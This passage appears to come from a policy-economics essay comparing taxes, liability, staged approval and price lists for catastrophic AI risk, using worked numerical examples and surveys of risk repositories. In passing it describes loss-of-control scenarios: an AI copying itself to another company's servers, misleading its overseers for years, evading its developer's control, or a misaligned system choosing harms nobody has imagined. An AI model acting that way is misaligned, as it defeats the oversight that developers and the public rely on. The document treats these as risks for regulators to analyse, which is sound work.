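Suppose an AI company decides how many copies of a system to run. Each extra copy adds less profit than the one before, and does more harm. Let c be how quickly the extra profit falls and d how quickly the extra harm rises. The regulator has to choose a tax or a limit before it knows exactly how profitable the copies will be, and σ² is the variance of its error. If it sets each instrument as well as it can, then:

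advantage of the tax = σ² × (c − d) ÷ (2c²)

The tax is better than the limit only when c is larger than d. With σ² at 4, c at 1 and d at 4, the limit is better by 6. Profit falls slowly as the company adds copies, so when business turns out slightly better than the regulator expected, the company pays the tax and runs many more of them. These extra copies are very damaging because harm rises steeply. With c at 4 and d at 1 instead, the company adds few copies in response, and the tax is better by 0.375.

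A limit is therefore most useful near a threshold beyond which harm rises sharply. For example, a disaster might become possible only once enough copies could work together. A limit can also cover a harm that nobody has named, provided that the limited activity causes it.

In Weitzman's basic model, not knowing the harm is no reason to choose a limit over a price. If the regulator is wrong about the harm, and this error is unrelated to its error about profit, it hurts a price and a limit equally. The choice between them depends instead on the regulator's ignorance of the company's profits. A model needs something more to explain why ignorance of the harm itself might favour permission.

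### Why taxes fail when people disagree about risk

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, add disagreement between the developer and the regulator about how much harm a system will cause. Their model has one AI developer, a regulator and two periods. The developer can release its system to everyone at once or test it on a limited number of users first. Each user causes some harm to everyone else. Nobody knows how much, but the developer expects less than the regulator does.

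To see the effect on a tax, suppose each user will pay €100 for the system. The regulator expects each user to cause €150 of harm to other people, and the developer expects €50. The regulator could tax the actual harm once it is known, which amounts to strict liability. The developer then expects a bill of €50, so it releases the system and expects to gain €50 per user, although the regulator expects society to lose €50. If the developer bears none of the harm itself, the gap between them is the difference in their beliefs:

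developer's expected gain = society's expected gain + (regulator's expected harm − developer's expected harm)

In the example, €50 = −€50 + (€150 − €50). The tax fails even though the developer is honest and can pay in full. This is a serious problem for liability, and Weil proposes compulsory insurance to address it, which brings in a company that may be more cautious than the developer. This works to the extent that insurers are less optimistic than the developer.

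The regulator could instead charge, before the release, the €150 of harm it expects. That would stop an immediate release to everyone, but it would not produce the right amount of testing. A developer that believes the system is safe expects the test to go well and lead to large sales, so it overvalues the test and runs it on too many people. A tax could correct for this if the regulator knew what the developer believed. If asked, developers would overstate their pessimism to lower their tax. A single tax rate for all developers has to be based on their average beliefs, so some tests would still be too large and others too small.

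### Approval in two stages

The policy that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend does not require the regulator to know the developer's beliefs. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise, it allows a test with a limited number of users, looks at the results, and then either approves the system for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it. The limit on the test is:

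number of testers = κ × (α × Λ × N ÷ κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

N is the population and κ is the number of testers needed to be certain of learning how harmful the system is. With fewer testers, the chance of learning this is (testers ÷ κ)^α, where α is less than 1. Λ is the expected gain per person from being able to make a better decision later, divided by the expected net harm of adding one more tester now, weighted for the relative importance of the two periods.

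For example, suppose N is 1 million, κ is 10,000, α is 0.5 and Λ is 1%. The regulator allows 2,500 testers, who have a 50% chance of revealing the harm. An optimistic developer might put Λ at 1.6% and want 6,400 testers. Every developer in the model wants a test at least as large as the one the regulator wants, so each uses the full allowance, and the limit works whatever the developer believes.

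Guerreiro and colleagues also show that the policy still works when a developer cannot pay for all the harm. A tax that took all the revenue of any developer who departed from the regulator's plan would have the same effect, so permission and price are less different than they look.

Testing of this kind already exists. Britain's financial regulator introduced a "sandbox" for limited trials of new products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a limited trial that the developer itself chose.

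Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome in their model by the regulator's beliefs, which is the model's most debatable assumption. If the developer in the example is right that each user does €50 of harm, a refusal costs society €50 for every user denied access. They accept that taxes on actual harm work well where developers know much more than regulators and the two mostly agree about the risk. With AI catastrophes, nobody has a track record that could settle whose beliefs are right.

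Two other assumptions of the benchmark model fit catastrophes poorly. The first is that harm is proportional to the number of users, so a test on 2,500 people out of 1 million does a quarter of a percent of the harm that full release would do in the same period. But an AI system that could help build a pathogen might need only one user to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the regulator can undo a release. If a release is irreversible, testing by release loses its purpose, and the regulator has to decide once whether to allow or forbid the system, based on what it expects. Regulators would then need tests that do not expose the public, such as trials in sealed conditions.

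### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Requiring permission is now an active proposal for AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines legislation for the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement and moderate the pace of the whole industry. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

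*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes rules under which the government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, and could also block training or use inside a company. The power over internal use goes beyond the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, which assumes a system does no harm until people outside the company use it. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Anthropic says it already waits 14 days.

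The required tests would look for a broad list of dangers, in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The power to block is wider, since a regulator could use it against a danger outside that list if somebody noticed one. The waiting period is more general still, because it gives people time to notice dangers of any kind.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's dominant firms shape its rules to suit themselves. He argued that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and do not work for the many small custom models that other companies use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

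The economics behind this is sound. If an assessment costs $20 million, it adds 0.2% to the costs of a company that spends $10 billion and 40% to those of one that spends $50 million. Guerreiro and colleagues also name capture as a significant risk of AI regulation. But a rule that helps Anthropic against smaller rivals may still reduce risk, and the plan would restrain Anthropic too. The burden on small companies would depend on how the law defined an advanced model. A high threshold would spare most of them, but it would give developers a reason to stay just below it, and safety advocates warn that smaller models can also be dangerous.

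### Who has to foresee the harm

All four devices remove the need to write a complete list, but each still relies on somebody's foresight or judgement.

| Device | Who must foresee or recognise the harm | Main benefits lost |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for any harm | The company or its insurer beforehand; a court must trace and value the harm afterwards | Products that mostly benefit people other than the developer |
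| General anti-avoidance clause | An official who knows the original harm and recognises a new way of causing it | Honest plans that companies drop because the rule is uncertain |
| Impact penalty | The AI system, by predicting how its options will change | Large improvements, because they are also large changes |
| Approval before action | The regulator or its testers, before the action | Time, safe products that regulators refuse, and some competition |

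Liability and anti-avoidance clauses let an agent go ahead unless somebody has a specific objection, whereas an approval rule makes it wait for permission. A regulator who finds a system's behaviour puzzling can refuse permission without describing what might go wrong, so approval can stop harms that nobody could have listed. In contract theory terms, approval moves the residual control rights from the company to the regulator.

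That power is expensive because it delays every company, including the safe ones. Under liability, a company that never hurts anyone pays only for its precautions and insurance, whereas under approval it must also wait. If a product is worth $10 billion a year to society, a 90-day delay costs about $2.5 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a disaster that would do $50 trillion of harm by more than 1 in 20,000. No reduction in risk could justify the same delay for a product whose worst plausible failure would do $1 billion of harm.

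## How much catastrophic risk a price list could cover

Approval delays safe products as well as dangerous ones, so a regulator might want to reserve it for risks that prices cannot handle. The regulator would then need to know how much of the total risk a price list covers. "Coverage" can mean the share of harm types on the list, those listed types' share of the probability of disaster, or their share of the expected loss.

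These shares can differ widely. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are ten types of disaster, and at most one disaster will happen this decade.

| Type of disaster | On the list? | Chance this decade | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight familiar types, taken together | Yes | 6% | $200 billion | $12 billion |
| A ninth type | No | 3% | $100 billion | $3 billion |
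| A tenth type | No | 1% | $4.5 trillion | $45 billion |

The list covers 80% of the types, 60% of the probability and 20% of the expected loss. A list with only the tenth type would cover 10% of the types but 75% of the expected loss. The number of entries can therefore overstate or understate how much a list protects people.

A regulator deciding how far to rely on prices should care about the share of expected loss that the price list covers. Researchers have mostly measured the share of disaster types it covers, which they can do by counting. Even a listed disaster is covered only to the extent that somebody would actually pay for it, and a company may be able to pay for only a small part of the largest ones.

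### What existing lists leave out

The AI Risk Repository is a public database that researchers at MIT and elsewhere compile from existing lists of AI risks. They sort the entries into broad subdomains, such as fraud or loss of privacy. At its release in August 2024, MIT CSAIL, one of the laboratories involved, reported that the average list mentioned 34% of the 23 subdomains. The most thorough mentioned 70%, and nearly a quarter mentioned less than 20%.

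The first version of the AI Risk Repository had about 770 entries from 43 lists, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), and it had been updated three times by December 2025. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2026) now reports 1,725 entries from 74 lists. The average list still covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, although the best now covers 20.

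The number of entries more than doubled, but the number of subdomains rose by only one, which covers risks from several AI systems interacting and appears in just 7% of the lists. The broad categories may be nearly complete, or they may have grown slowly because the researchers fitted new entries into an existing scheme where they could. People who write such lists also probably read one another's work, so they may share the same blind spots. The percentages treat the pooled list as complete, so a harm missing from all 74 lists does not lower any list's score.

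Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, so the repository cannot show what share of expected loss any price list covers. A short entry does not mean a small risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that they may have found few unsolved problems in some areas because nobody understands those areas well enough to say what the problems are.

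A risk on a researcher's list may still be missing from the law. In April 2026, researchers from MIT and CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, used a language model to match more than 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents to categories that include the repository's (*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, CSET, 2026). The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that security flaws, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency were among the risks that appeared in the most documents. Concentration of power, environmental harm, interacting AI systems, the devaluation of human work and the welfare of AI systems appeared in the fewest.

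The *AI Governance Map* is only a rough guide. Most of the documents are American, many are proposals that never became law, and the language model tended to mark risks as covered when they were not. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has not finished validating the classifications, and it tells readers in its notes to disregard the high score for "governance failure" because the model handled the term poorly.

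In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 laws, declarations and company policies on 29 kinds of risk. A document earned 0 for ignoring a risk, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. When Franklin grouped the risks into eight broad categories, the documents ignored the category in 58% of cases, only mentioned it in 30%, had specific provisions without enforcement in 10% and had provisions with enforcement in 2%.

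Company policies scored highest on the risks that companies already work on. Anthropic's policy averaged 2.3 on alignment and control and 2.3 on security and conflict, compared with 1.3 and 0.5 for the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic's policy averaged only 0.3 on economic risks, and no voluntary policy scored a 3 on any risk.

These scores are one person's judgement, though Franklin published the reasoning behind them. Someone has to collect a price, so only the 2% of these documents with enforcement could contain one, and even that 2% may include documents without a price, because audits or licences also earn a 3. But ordinary liability law can make a company pay for a harm that no AI document mentions, so Franklin's scores are better evidence of how little lawmakers have written specifically for AI than of how much companies might have to pay.

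### The catastrophes named in law and company policy

Rules aimed specifically at catastrophes have much shorter lists. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The AI model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
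- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists the same four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers who follow it must also look for other risks of comparable scale, which a fixed list of charges cannot require.

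Companies choose their own risk categories. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that could speed up their own improvement. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version also covered manipulation and systems that might undermine human control. Anthropic's thresholds that year focused on weapons and automating AI research. Companies revise these documents often, so these details go out of date quickly.

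All of these lists include some kind of weapon, and most include cyberattacks and loss of control. Most omit concentration of power. The agreement supports including the shared items, but it is weak evidence that the lists are complete, because the people who draft them consult many of the same experts.

Broad category names can also make a list look more complete than it is. "Loss of control" could describe a system that copies itself to another company's servers, one that misleads its overseers for years, or something nobody has thought of. A charge for it would cover only the forms the regulator knew how to measure.

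None of these documents sets a price that rises with the harm. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, for example when a company fails to report a serious incident. The maximum is the same however many people the incident hurts.

### Expert estimates of probability

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the chance that each of the repository's 24 kinds of risk would lead to a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The survey ran over three rounds in late 2025, and between rounds the experts could read one another's reasons and change their answers.

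| Risk | Chance if current practices continue | Chance with practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Adding up the figures for the listed risks and dividing by the total would not give a reliable share, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could belong in either of the first two rows. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen, and they caution against inferring that from the separate figures.

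The survey also cannot give shares of expected loss, because its highest severity grade covers everything from a million deaths to human extinction. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030. A 0.35% chance of 800 million deaths means 2.8 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 80,000. A 21.5% chance of one million deaths means 215,000. These forecasts came from different people using different definitions, but they show that a regulator could list the most likely catastrophes and still miss most of the expected deaths.

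The answers do help identify gaps in existing rules. The experts put concentration of power and environmental harm above 10% even with safeguards, and both are among the least mentioned subjects in governance documents.

### Estimating unseen types from rare ones

All of these figures concern harms that somebody has named. Statisticians have a way to estimate how much is missing from a list, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War. The Good-Turing rule is:

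share of future incidents of unseen types ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ incidents so far

Suppose a regulator has records of 200 AI incidents, and 30 of them are the only example of their type. The Good-Turing rule predicts that about 15% of future incidents will be of types not yet on record.

This is because 30 of the 200 incidents are the only ones of their type. If one incident were removed at random, there would be a 15% chance that its type did not appear among the other 199. The next incident should be about as likely to be of a new type, though with only 200 incidents, this estimate could easily be off by several percentage points.

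This could be useful for everyday harms. Documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*. If the 15% applied to a year like 2025, about 54 incidents would be of new types that a price list based on the existing record would not cover.

How much catastrophic risk a price list could cover depends on how finely the regulator divides harms into types. A new scam that uses a cloned voice is a familiar harm if the regulator treats all fraud as one type, but it may be a new one if the regulator separates scams by method. Coverage also depends on how people file incidents. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) note in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* that MIT's database puts each incident under a single domain, although many incidents span several. An unusual combination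 of familiar harms could therefore be filed under a familiar category and go unnoticed.

A more serious problem is that the rule assumes future incidents will come from the same process as past ones, and a price changes that process. Suppose that without a price there would be 100 incidents next year, 85 of familiar types and 15 of new ones. The regulator charges for every familiar type and prevents 80% of those incidents, or 68. But in 30% of the prevented cases, about 20, companies or their AI systems do something new instead, and that causes an incident too.

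| | Familiar types | New types | Total | Share that is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No price | 85 | 15 | 100 | 15% |
| Price, no shifts | 17 | 15 | 32 | 47% |
| Price, with shifts | 17 | 35 | 52 | 67% |

The share of incidents that are of new types rises even without any shifts, because the price prevents familiar incidents. To detect shifts, the regulator has to watch the number of incidents of new types, which rises from 15 to 35 only in the last row. It would also have to allow for growth in AI use, which could raise that number by itself.

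The rule also counts all incidents equally, however much harm they cause. If the 15% of new incidents included one that killed a million people, that 15% would account for nearly all the harm. A record of 200 small incidents contains little information about events of that size.

### Observed, imagined and unimagined events

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from the opposite end, with catastrophes that have never happened. They divide these possible events and the ones on record into three groups:

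total risk = risk from observed events + risk from imagined events + risk from unimagined events

People can move events from the third group to the second by thinking of them. Carpenter and colleagues want institutions to do this regularly. One team would write a detailed story of a disaster, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The results would update a running estimate of total risk, and the teams would start again with a new story.

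The US government already does something like this for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, given 100 pounds of TNT, a stated amount of radioactive caesium and a south-west wind. No such attack has happened, but this much detail lets an insurer work out which of its customers would be in the path of the dust.

The gain from this work depends on how much people would have noticed anyway. If q is the chance that an analyst would take account of a scenario without any organised speculation, the analyst will on average miss:

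missed risk = (1 − q) × yearly chance of the event × loss if it happens

Suppose an AI disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $500 billion. Its expected loss is $500 million a year. If q is 0.2, the analyst's estimate will be too low by $400 million a year on average, and a charge based on that estimate will be too low as well.

Separating the storytellers from the underwriters is meant to stop a frightening story from inflating the estimated probability. This works only if the underwriters are calmer than the storytellers. Carpenter and colleagues also consider underwriters who share the alarm. Speculation could then lead a regulator to ban something harmless. There is also no actual disaster to check the estimates against.

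This method can lengthen a price list, but a regulator can't use it to judge how complete the list is. If a team's latest stories added little to the total, the list might be nearly finished, or the team might have run out of ideas. Carpenter and colleagues give no figure for the unimagined group, and they acknowledge that people tend to imagine disasters that resemble familiar ones and that a team may grow overconfident because it has imagined so many. Their estimates also focus on sudden losses, so they would mostly leave out a slow concentration of power.

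Carpenter and colleagues also warn that a misaligned AI system might favour harmful actions that people have not imagined, since nobody would be looking for them. They therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret. A regulator could use secret scenarios to test a system before approval, but could not easily put them on a price list, because a company has to know about a charge to respond to it.

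Any estimate of the share of catastrophic risk that a price list could cover has to rest on judgement. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) over the next hundred years at one in six. He put the chance of such a catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks at one in 30, about a fifth of the total. If he is right, a list of every foreseen risk could cover at most around 80% of the risk.

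Ord offered his figures as rough personal estimates, and AI has changed a great deal since 2020. His "unforeseen" group includes all technologies, not just AI. He also counted AI systems with the wrong goals as a foreseen risk, at one in ten, although such systems could cause a catastrophe in ways nobody has described. If a regulator could charge only for the ways of causing a catastrophe that it could describe, its list would omit well over a fifth of the risk.

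### An estimate of the net effect

Coverage alone does not determine how much a price list would help, because the price may also increase the risks it leaves out. A simple formula combines the two effects:

net reduction in risk = c × e × (1 − s × k)

The symbols mean the following:

- c is the share of total expected loss that comes from listed harms.
- e is the part of that listed risk which the price removes.
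- s is the part of the removed risk that shifts to unlisted harms instead of disappearing.
- k is the severity of what replaces it, measured in expected loss. At a k of 4, each €1 of expected loss that shifts comes back as €4.

Suppose c is 0.7, e is 0.8 and s is 0.3. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them for AI catastrophes. If the total risk starts at 100 units, the calculation goes like this:

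| Step | With k = 1 | With k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed risk at the start | 70 | 70 |
| Listed risk the price removes | 56 | 56 |
| Part of this that shifts | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| New unlisted risk | 16.8 | 67.2 |
| Total risk afterwards | 60.8 | 111.2 |

The same price list lowers total risk by 39% in the first case and raises it by 11% in the second.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at 0.7, 0.8, 0.3 and 1.

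| Input | Range | Net reduction at the low end | Net reduction at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.3 to 0.9 | 17% | 50% |
| e | 0.1 to 0.9 | 5% | 44% |
| s | 0 to 0.6 | 56% | 22% |
| k | 0.5 to 10 | 48% | −112% |

The ranges are also guesses, but they have some basis. Ord's figures suggest a c of up to 0.8, though a list of measurable harms might cover far less. A low e would fit disasters too large for a company to pay for. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues expected practical safeguards to cut the four risks in the earlier table by about 40% to 60%, but they were not asked about prices. An s of 0.6 is close to the 57% offset that Gibson found among polluting companies in a working paper. In the three-plan example, moving from A to B avoided 70 of listed harm and added 500 of unlisted harm, so k is about 7.

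Over these ranges, k matters most. It is the only input that makes the price harmful by itself, and at a k of 10 the total risk more than doubles. The other three inputs are shares, so they cannot exceed 1, but an unlisted disaster could be hundreds of times worse than the harm it replaces.

The price increases total risk when s × k is greater than 1 and reduces it when the product is less than 1. This product plays the same role as k in the earlier rule that the best price is 1 − k. If the replacement is four times as severe, the price increases total risk when more than a quarter of the removed risk shifts. If it is a hundred times as severe, the price does so when more than 1% shifts.

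A regulator who is unsure about k should use its average value, not its most likely one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that k is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 30, with the other inputs as before. The price will probably cut the risk by 39%. But the small chance of a very bad substitute raises the average k to 3.9, so s × k is 1.17 and expected risk rises by about 10%.

The formula leaves out cases where a price also reduces unlisted harms, as the sulphur dioxide permits did. If a price also removed 2 units of unlisted risk for every 10 units of listed risk it removed, s × k would be −0.2 and the total reduction would be 67%.

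The inputs can also affect one another. A higher price may raise e, but it also gives companies more reason to look for unlisted plans, which may raise s. More capable AI systems may raise s too.

Because c and e only scale the result, raising either can increase total risk. With k at 4 and s at 0.3, lengthening the list so that c rises from 0.7 to 0.9 changes the increase in risk from 11% to 14%. If an approval rule instead stopped half of the shifts, s would fall to 0.15 and the original list would cut total risk by 22%.

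Which entries are added matters more than how many. Adding a charge for road noise to Ireland's CO2 tax would not have made diesels much less attractive. A charge for NOx priced the harm that buyers were moving towards. If the extra entries that raise c to 0.9 also removed the most tempting substitutes, so that s fell to 0.1, the price list would cut total risk by 43% even with k at 4.

A regulator could learn something about s through experiments like the simulated shop, but it could estimate k only for substitutes it had already identified, and would have to guess how severe the rest were.
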